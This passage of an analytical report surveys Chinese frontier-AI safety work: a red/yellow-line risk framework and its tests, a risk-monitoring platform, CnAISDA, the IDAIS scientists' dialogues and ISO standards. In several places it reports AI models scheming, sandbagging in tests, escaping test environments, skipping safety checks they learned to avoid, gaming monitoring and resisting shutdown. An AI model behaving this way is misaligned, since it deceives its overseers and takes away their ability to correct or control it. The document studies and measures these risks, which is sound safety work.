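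Another difficulty is that the threshold also depends on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example because its DNA suppliers must screen orders. This makes sense for a service offered in one country, but published weights also reach countries without screening, so their threshold should presumably suit the least protected country.

Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh all these factors together instead of setting a test for each, which gives a company room to reach the conclusion it prefers. The American developer xAI instead uses a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That threshold is too loose for weapons, but outsiders can see it and object to it.

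### What the companion study found

The two organisations immediately tried out the lines on real models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 18 leading models in seven areas. The table gives six of these, and the seventh was fraud by groups of cooperating agents. Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests, and Chen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab did the rest.

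| Area | What the testers looked for | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Success in hacking exercises and in attacks without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | AI development outside the limits people intended | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Ability and inclination to copy itself | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
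| Scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately poor performance in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge; finding faults in laboratory protocols | Most models possibly yellow |

No model crossed a red line. The results for biology and chemistry are the least certain, because the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. They thought a firmer answer would require more detailed study of the threats.

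These results quickly became outdated. By September 2026 TC260 was describing models that had escaped from test environments and broken into real systems, so the green result for cyberattacks is no longer reassuring. Even at the time, a green result only meant that the testers had failed to bring out a dangerous ability, perhaps because they had not tried hard enough or because the model had hidden it.

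The persuasion result raises a different problem, because the framework requires stronger safeguards and authorisation for models in the yellow zone. If most models on the market are in that zone and companies keep selling them without changes, either the yellow line for persuasion is too low or the companies are ignoring a real danger. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI need to settle which it is, because developers who get used to ignoring one yellow line may also ignore the one for biology.

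Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* appeared in February 2026. It covers five areas and leaves out biology, chemistry and fraud between agents. The hacking scenarios are more complex than before, and one set of tests measures how well language models persuade each other. The testers also studied what they call "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools. For example, an agent that writes software might find that it finishes sooner when it skips the safety checks, save this as a lesson and apply it to every later job. A test on the day of release would miss the problem because the agent would not yet have learned the shortcut.

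Version 1.5 also proposes and tests measures against these dangers, and the laboratory has released a toolkit called DeepSafe with more than 25 safety datasets. Foreign evaluators can therefore repeat some of the work without joining a committee or asking permission. It is unclear how many have done so. A Tsinghua University website describes the Chen and colleagues study as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any.

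### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A study like this tests models at one point in time, whereas Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests so that people can follow the trend. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, including what version 1.5 left out. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

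Each model gets two scores in each domain. The capability score comes from tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and the safety score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and answers honestly. A risk index combines the two, so a model is riskier if it has a higher capability score or a lower safety score. Concordia AI's launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, does not include the formula. A simple version would multiply capability by the shortfall from a perfect safety score. A model that scored 60 for capability and 70 for safety would then have an index of 60 × 0.30, or 18. If its successor scored 90 and 75, the index would rise by a quarter to 90 × 0.25, or 22.5, despite the better safety score.

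In the year before the first report, the highest index rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The highest index tracks the riskiest model released so far, so it cannot fall when safer models are released. It is a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could choose from but a poor guide to the average model. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in the three misuse domains and then declined, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

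The separate tests are easier to interpret than the indices:

| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in biological protocols | Four models did better than human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
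| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of getting round safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The biology results are the most worrying, because some models could already correct an experiment better than a specialist, and many would answer most harmful questions. Models that reason at length before answering scored much higher than other models on capability but roughly the same on safety.

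Wagner and Lindblad reported in Concordia AI's newsletter in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is probably because misuse is easier to work on. A developer can collect dangerous questions and train a model to refuse them, and Chinese developers already do something similar for filing. No equivalent list of questions exists for teaching a model to accept being switched off.

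Loss of control is also harder to measure. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning indicator, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is sensible, but a model that is truthful in conversation could still take permissions nobody gave it when working as an agent. Testing whether a model resists shutdown would be a more direct measure.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. By August it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards against misuse improve, because capability can grow faster than safety, as in the example above. But version 2.0 may use new tests or a new scale, so it would be unwise to compare this rise with the percentages from 2025. A threshold on the platform is also not necessarily a red line in the framework,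 where red lines are real-world outcomes rather than scores. When a model crosses a threshold, people who know the threat should examine the model more closely.

The findings on loss of control make it look questionable that Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open weights increase. They leave it off because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right that it doesn't make models misbehave more often, but a developer that finds its open model deceiving its overseers cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues make nearly the same point under accidents, where they warn that a flaw such as the ability to game monitoring can spread to every product built on an open model. They say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

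### Whether developers have taken it up

In 2025, Chinese AI companies did not appear to have public safety frameworks of their own. *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compares the safety policies of eight companies. It names a framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the reviewers found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. METR's list of twelve developers with published policies includes no Chinese companies either.

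A published policy does not prove good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found them weak. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Z.AI had all spoken about existential risk, but that none of the four companies had turned this into quantitative safety plans or credible internal controls. Still, critics can hold a company to a weak policy and press it to improve, whereas without one they have only its general promises, such as the AIIA commitments.

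Z.AI moved furthest in 2026. When it released GLM-5.3 that August, it opened access in stages, citing the danger that people could use the model for harm as well as good. It vetted security partners and had them test the model first under controlled conditions. It then widened access, including through an online interface for developers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

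This staged release is close to what the framework recommends for the yellow zone, and it put Z.AI at a disadvantage, because developers of open models compete partly on how soon people can download them. It is the best evidence so far that a Chinese developer will delay a release because of frontier risk. But the account comes from Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI. They don't report what the security partners found, which line the model had approached, or whether any result would have kept the weights private. Without the reasons for moving from one stage to the next, readers can't tell whether Z.AI made a real decision at each stage or just followed a timetable.

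In November, Z.AI staff helped write the open-weight framework under the company's name. The framework advises developers to suspend a release when a model crosses a red line. Its recommendations are addressed to developers in general, so Z.AI has not promised to follow them. The company could easily go further by publishing a page that lists its own red lines, the tests for each and the person who can stop a release.

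Other companies have taken narrower steps. Wagner and Lindblad reported in October that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. They also described DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. These steps are all useful, and reward hacking is a central problem in alignment research, but none of them is a public commitment to stop at a particular level of danger.

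A regulator could change this faster than persuasion will. If the CAC asked developers for their red lines during filing, most large companies would probably have them within months, and many would start from this framework because it is in Chinese and the testing tools already exist. Concordia AI could first propose a voluntary standard through WG9. Nobody outside a company now checks whether it follows the framework, though Tse and colleagues recommend independent audits for open models more capable than the best closed ones.

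Foreign experts have easier access to this work than to almost any standards project in China. Concordia AI held workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai in 2026, the second with the American research group FAR.AI, and Stephen Casper, a specialist in the safety of open models at Harvard, commented on the draft. Concordia AI also contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement of research priorities, lists Zhou and Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, as members of its steering committee, though as individuals. A foreign laboratory that disagreed with one of the yellow lines could raise this with the people who drew it and test the same open models to support its case.

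## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the scientists' dialogues

Shanghai AI Lab is one of the eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Most of those institutes are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and ten jurisdictions had one by the time CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025.

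Several people behind CnAISDA had been meeting foreign colleagues since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists sign joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms for AI.

### An association in English, a network in Chinese

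CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "Research Network" with "Association". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the word order may differ to suit different audiences, with more emphasis on safety abroad and on development at home. "Association" also avoids confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not initially include China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

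CnAISDA's Chinese name is more accurate. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget. The address and telephone number on its website were Tsinghua's, and the site seemed to exist only in English.

The association's founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two MIIT institutes, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues found the last of these the most surprising, because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy. It provides services to government and industry and does some military work. The researchers suggest it may be there to help with administration or to represent the development side.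 It has some interest in safety, since it published the 2025 study that lists loss of control among the ethical risks of AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who helped build CnAISDA, wrote that it had government support. No ministry has clearly claimed the association, though the National Development and Reform Commission may have backed it.

### Why the founders joined existing institutions together

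At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. A month later, the Communist Party's third plenum called for a system of AI safety supervision. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began setting up institutions, some of which presented themselves on their websites as China's institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led a municipal safety institute in Beijing.

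A network let the government avoid choosing among these groups. Canada, France and India had already spread the work across existing bodies in a similar way. A new Chinese agency would have needed money, a ministry to oversee it and probably some of the authority that the CAC and MIIT already held, so the founders would have had to win several arguments inside the government before going to Paris. A network let them keep their jobs and use their existing foreign contacts.

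The disadvantage is that no member has to do anything for the network. A foreign institute might find that a Chinese open-weight model gives useful help with a pathogen and want a confidential second opinion. It could write to CnAISDA, but someone would then have to decide whether CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab should repeat the test, who would pay for it, and whether MIIT needs to know. An agency director could settle this in an afternoon, but each member of a network has to ask its own superiors.

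### CnAISDA and the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the usual comparison. The figures below come from Singer and colleagues and date from June 2025.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | Government body created for the purpose |
| Staff | None of its own visible | More than 100 full-time |
| Annual budget | None of its own visible | £50 million at its founding |
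| Testing | Left to the members | Tests frontier models itself |
| Research | Left to the members | Includes "safety cases", in which a developer sets out structured reasons for thinking a system is safe |

The British institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its influence comes from evidence, such as the 19 unauthorised actions by agents that it recorded in controlled tests. In China, the CAC can use its filing process to hold back a service meant for the public, but CnAISDA has no known role in that process. A foreign official who wants to know what China checks before a launch would therefore learn more from the CAC, or from someone who drafts its standards, than from CnAISDA.

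CnAISDA members CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab have tested models and published the results under their own names, but CnAISDA itself does not appear to have published any tests.

CnAISDA itself has mostly produced proposals and meetings. In the English version of its launch document, it called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds. Someone reading the Chinese version could take this as a request for better monitoring, while someone reading the English might expect agreed test scores that trigger action. CnAISDA also wanted the international community to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is a strong proposal given how many open-weight models Chinese companies publish. In July 2025, it hosted the session that launched the Commitments Framework.

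A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They discussed evaluation methods and whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated testing and argued that reproducible evaluations build trust. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is.

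The subjects were technical, and the evening was probably more useful than most conference sessions. But 17 months after the launch, the work presented was still by individual members. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, which suggests that CnAISDA's own role was not settled.

### A diplomatic body or a safety body

Singer and colleagues give reasons for both hope and doubt. They see CnAISDA as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. These experts have access to senior officials, and Xue advises the State Council. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI whose official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi used similar words in July 2026, and TC260 repeated them in version 3.0 of its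 framework.

The government may have wanted a seat in international meetings more than it wanted new safety work. CnAISDA lets China take part without putting any new burden on its developers. Singer and colleagues think this is probably the main reason for the official backing, and the English-only website fits that explanation well. MIRI listed CnAISDA among its promising signals from China in 2026, but it relied partly on their study and on CnAISDA's website, so its memo adds little independent support for the hopeful reading.

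The doubters seem to be right about CnAISDA as an organisation. It has been a diplomatic body with very good technical members. It still has some value, because a foreign institute that wants to invite Chinese testers at least knows whom to contact, and the members may gain influence at home because foreigners consult them. One published test with a foreign institute would do a lot to change this assessment.

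### Five dialogues in less than three years

IDAIS is less official than CnAISDA. Yao founded it in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the meetings. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Cold War scientists' conferences that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

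| Meeting | Main subject | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Bans on systems with certain dangerous abilities |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verifying them |
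| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people | Compulsory testing and monitoring, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release, limits on access, shared warnings |

In Beijing the scientists asked for a ban on developing AI that could copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, or deceive its creators. The ban would also cover AI that helped people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The group's website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories, 13 of them from Chinese institutions or companies. These 13 included Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Zeng, the head of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. The best-known foreign signatories were Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The next day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese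 officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

The London meeting, on 17–19 April 2026, was about more immediate dangers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Zhang's institute, names all four founders among the participants and prints the statement in both languages. The participants judged that people or groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Their main requests were:

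- Governments and developers should agree on levels of cyberattack ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A legal agreement should back these thresholds, because voluntary promises are not enough.
- Defenders should get access to powerful models first, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.
- The leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, should be able to test models for cyber and biological dangers themselves, and should share warnings of attacks.
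- Developers of open-weight models should study and adopt ways of removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.
- Governments should coordinate compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

Loss of control, which had dominated the Shanghai meeting, appeared mostly as a warning at the end. The narrower subject may help diplomatically, because American and Chinese officials both want to stop criminal gangs from shutting down hospitals, even if they disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control.

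Although the scientists' joint statement was careful, its English and Chinese texts give different figures for what is at stake. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese text, presented as the official translation, has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The error does not affect the recommendations, but a similar error in a test threshold would be serious.

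### Whether anyone acted on the statements

On 29 February 2024, ten days before the scientists met in Beijing, TC260 named most of the dangers covered by their red lines in the technical document that preceded the generative AI standard. The ideas were evidently circulating among the drafters before the scientists' statement. Six months after the meeting, the committee published version 1.0 of its governance framework, which included AI that copies itself and seeks power, but these items may not have come from the red lines. No Chinese standard has since banned the development of systems with these abilities.

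Shanghai AI Lab has a closer connection to the dialogues. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement in 2024, after discussions that covered early warning thresholds. The lab published its framework of red and yellow lines with Concordia AI in July 2025, the same month it co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue. Its director had already proposed such lines in 2024, so the dialogues may have encouraged the work without being its source.

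Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the company signed the Seoul commitments two months later. In August 2026, four months after the London meeting, Zhipu let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, which is close to what the scientists had asked for. The dialogues may have helped persuade the company, or its leaders may have gone to Beijing because they already took the problem seriously. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

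IDAIS is less connected to the people who write Chinese standards. The signatories on its website include the chair of the European committee on AI standards but nobody from CESI or CAICT. A request for compulsory testing therefore has to pass through several other people before it reaches a drafter who could make it a requirement. Inviting two or three engineers who draft for TC260 would be an easy improvement.

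### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference, an annual meeting in Wuzhen, in eastern China, is a venue with closer ties to the regulator. The CAC was a main organiser before the conference became an international organisation in 2022, and the two remain close. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led a report on AI governance for the conference's committee of AI experts.

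Foreign safety researchers rarely co-lead a document for a body so close to the CAC. None of TC260's main AI drafting lists includes a foreign organisation. The report could give a standards drafter a useful definition or argument, but it has no formal rank in the Chinese system, and no known standard has adopted its recommendations. The co-leaders did not need to share a model or a confidential test to write it.

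The conference is also a place to meet engineers. At Wuzhen in November 2026, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on trust and identity for people and AI agents, wanted to find out how Chinese agents could work with systems built elsewhere. This was a practical question to raise with people who use China's new standards, which give agents their own way to identify themselves. Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, reported that Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm were also exhibiting there.

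### The joint work so far

A technical channel should let specialists do something they could not do alone, such as repeat each other's tests or learn quickly about a dangerous failure. Chinese and foreign organisations have done some joint work of this kind, though much less than one would expect from the number of meetings.

| Kind of work | What has happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Singapore and BAAI have worked together on red-teaming | Any published joint test by CnAISDA itself |
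| Shared methods | Shanghai AI Lab has released its testing tools; CnAISDA members have presented theirs to foreigners | Evidence that both sides run the same tests and compare results |
| Joint writing | International AI Safety Report, World Internet Conference report, Singapore research priorities | Agreed tests or pass marks |
| Incident exchange | The US and China have agreed to set up a channel | Published rules, or any known use |

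The red-teaming with Singapore, which Singer and colleagues mention, is the strongest example because the partners tried to find faults in AI systems rather than describing faults for others to look for. Singapore is well placed for such work because the head of its AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and its government has twice brought scientists together to agree on research priorities. The second meeting, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

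The joint writing is also substantive. Zeng and Zhang advised on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. Authors who must agree on a paragraph about loss of control learn where their colleagues disagree. But they can still finish the report without knowing whether their laboratories would get the same result from the same model.

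Comparing results would require little trust, since so many Chinese models are open and neither side would have to share a secret one. A British and a Chinese laboratory could each download the same model and give it the same 200 tasks, each interrupted by an instruction to stop. If the model kept working in 3 per cent of tasks at one laboratory and 11 per cent at the other, they could compare their settings to look for the cause. CnAISDA could arrange this through two of its members and publish both sets of results, even with no budget of its own.

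### What limits the cooperation

The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, so American suppliers generally need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by export controls. The listing does not forbid conversations at conferences, but a cautious lawyer may still advise an American laboratory against a joint project. BAAI's membership could also make Americans nervous about working with CnAISDA, even on projects that don't involve BAAI. Singer and colleagues add that American lawmakers have proposed limits on AI research with China.

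Security is also a problem, because testers who know how to bring out a model's ability to attack a computer network know something an attacker would like to know. The London participants asked countries to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid people to give undisclosed details of software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese tester whose model found a new flaw in an American hospital system could tell the software's maker, but not a foreign safety institute. Tests of refusal or shutdown mostly avoid these problems.

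Travel seems to be another obstacle. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States, although many of the scientists work there. Visas and official permission were probably part of the reason, though the organisers may have preferred places acceptable to both sides. Scientists in different countries can test the same open model without travelling.

CnAISDA also lacks an obvious counterpart in Washington. The US AI Safety Institute lost its founding director soon after the change of president in 2025, and in June of that year the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept many of the institute's functions, but it is part of a government department, while CnAISDA is a network with an unclear relationship to its government. An American official could reasonably ask whether a promise from CnAISDA would bind anyone.

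### What the government talks leave to technical bodies

Britain has had an easier relationship with China. It invited China to the Bletchley summit, and its safety institute has approached Chinese organisations. The two governments also discuss AI directly, but these contacts do not seem to have led to a published joint test.

The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of who attended. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but they held no further formal discussions of AI risk until 2026.

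After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would resume talks on AI. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), did not specify the participants or topics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, whom the London scientists had warned about a month earlier.

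*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, collected more detailed ideas from Chinese specialists. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed exchanges on how to test AI safety, exercises based on possible accidents, and a way to report incidents, because one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to exchange testing and red-teaming methods, but warned that China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could do most of this work.

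Instead, both governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis also predicted that they would pay more attention to trade-related matters such as export controls. In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the economic and trade consultations.

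*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Bessent had proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue and an incident channel, with another round of talks due by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

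Bessent went a little further in November, saying that talks in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the clearest opening for technical bodies so far, but CnAISDA, CAICT and the American centre do not appear to have been given a task in the public accounts of the talks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. At the summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

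American advisers disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls and includes technical experts in both delegations. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that Beijing will negotiate about safety in good faith and wants stricter export controls to change Beijing's calculations, but he also accepts a narrow dialogue. Both positions would allow the two sides to compare tests on public models, which would reveal very little even if one side had joined mainly for diplomatic reasons.

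The incident channel needs engineers more urgently. Suppose an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model shuts down an American port's scheduling system. A trade official in Beijing can quickly reply that the government did not order it, but the Americans will also want to know which version of the model the agent used, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and how to stop other copies from doing the same thing. The developer might know, and CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could check the developer's answers by testing the model. If the two governments wait until an incident to decide whom to call, they will probably lose the first few hours, when a warning would be most useful.

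## Chinese participation in international AI standards

Chinese and American engineers already work together on SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its work doesn't depend on summits or trade talks. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and an Alibaba engineer leads its project on the risks of generative AI. SC 42 is slow and its standards are voluntary, but foreign specialists can help draft them without having a company in China. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, does not allow this.

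### How SC 42 works

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one per country. The SAC represents China, ANSI the United States and BSI Britain. A company or ministry that wants to change a draft normally has to work through its national body. Participating members each have one vote, however many experts they send. Observing members receive the documents and can comment on them. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts took part in the April 2026 plenary, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*.

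Working groups do the drafting. SC 42 has five of its own, on foundations, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computational methods, and it shares others with neighbouring committees. National bodies nominate the experts, who then speak for themselves and not for their country. A convenor chairs each group, and a project leader looks after each text. The main stages, which ISO numbers from 00 to 95, are these:

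| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preliminary | Members explore an idea |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start; two thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must offer experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until they broadly agree |
| Enquiry | All ISO and IEC national bodies can vote on the draft |
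| Approval | Members take a final vote |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text, which members later review |

A technical specification, a lower-ranking document for subjects that are still developing, skips the enquiry stage.

These rules make it hard for one country to push a text through. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary. If all 25 voted on a proposal that needed two thirds, 17 would have to agree and nine could block it. China has one of those votes, and European bodies have 12. The European bodies coordinate their positions through the European standards organisations, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a survey of AI standards that a CAICT researcher co-led.

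### Who represents China

The SAC holds China's membership, but much of the work falls to TC28's AI subcommittee, whose secretariat is at CESI. As the mirror committee for SC 42, the subcommittee follows the international drafts and prepares Chinese positions on them. An expert's employer usually proposes them to the subcommittee, and the SAC then registers them with ISO. The market regulator describes its role as organising leading companies and research institutions. It is unclear how the regulator chooses between qualified candidates.

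SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counted more than 100 registered Chinese experts in December 2025, including the convenors of the working groups on data and on computational methods.

TC260 mirrors a different international subcommittee, SC 27, which covers information security. A foreign expert who raises loss of control in SC 42 may therefore be talking to Chinese delegates who don't draft China's own rules on the subject. CESI is the main link between TC260 and SC 42, because it runs the secretariat of SC 42's Chinese mirror and leads the drafting of several TC260 documents.

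### What the November 2026 figures count

China is leading the development of 78 international AI standards in ISO and IEC, according to the latest figures, which Sun Wei, an official at the market regulator, gave on 24 November 2026 (Wang 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, Xinhua). Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover applications such as smart cities and manufacturing. CNR also reported that China has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, and 155 registrations in SC 42.

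The last figure uses a Chinese unit that counts a person once for each registration, so someone who belongs to three working groups counts three times. If the average expert belonged to 1.5 groups, 155 registrations would mean about 103 people, which is consistent with SESEC's count from the year before.

"Led" is vaguer, and normally means that China proposed the project or that a Chinese expert is its project leader. The leader writes the first draft, decides much of its structure and suggests how to answer each comment. This gives the leader real influence, particularly over which problems the group discusses, but the leader cannot publish anything that the other members reject.

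The total also includes projects at very different stages. One of Sun's examples, a standard on using AI to run a smart city, has experts from 16 countries but has only just become a formal project. Another, on predicting when industrial equipment will need repair, already has a published first part.

According to SESEC's list for SC 42, Chinese experts had led six published texts by December 2025 and were leading five more. SC 42 had published 37 texts by that August, so Chinese experts had led roughly one in six. Only two of the six are full international standards, one on data quality and the other on the architecture of knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, and the other two are technical reports, which contain information but no requirements.

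Officials have some reason to count participation in international standards generously, because the government's 2024 plan set a target for it. Local governments also count their participation. At the 2025 Hongqiao International Economic Forum, Shanghai claimed to have "led or joined" 53 international AI standards, but such a count can include standards on which one local engineer commented.

Adoption is a better measure of influence. A single text that companies in forty countries use matters more than ten that nobody reads.

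### The guide to generative AI risks

The Chinese-led project closest to AI safety is ISO/IEC TS 25568, a guide to handling risks in generative AI systems. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use such systems. It covers what they should aim for, where risks come from, who should deal with them, and how to analyse and reduce them.

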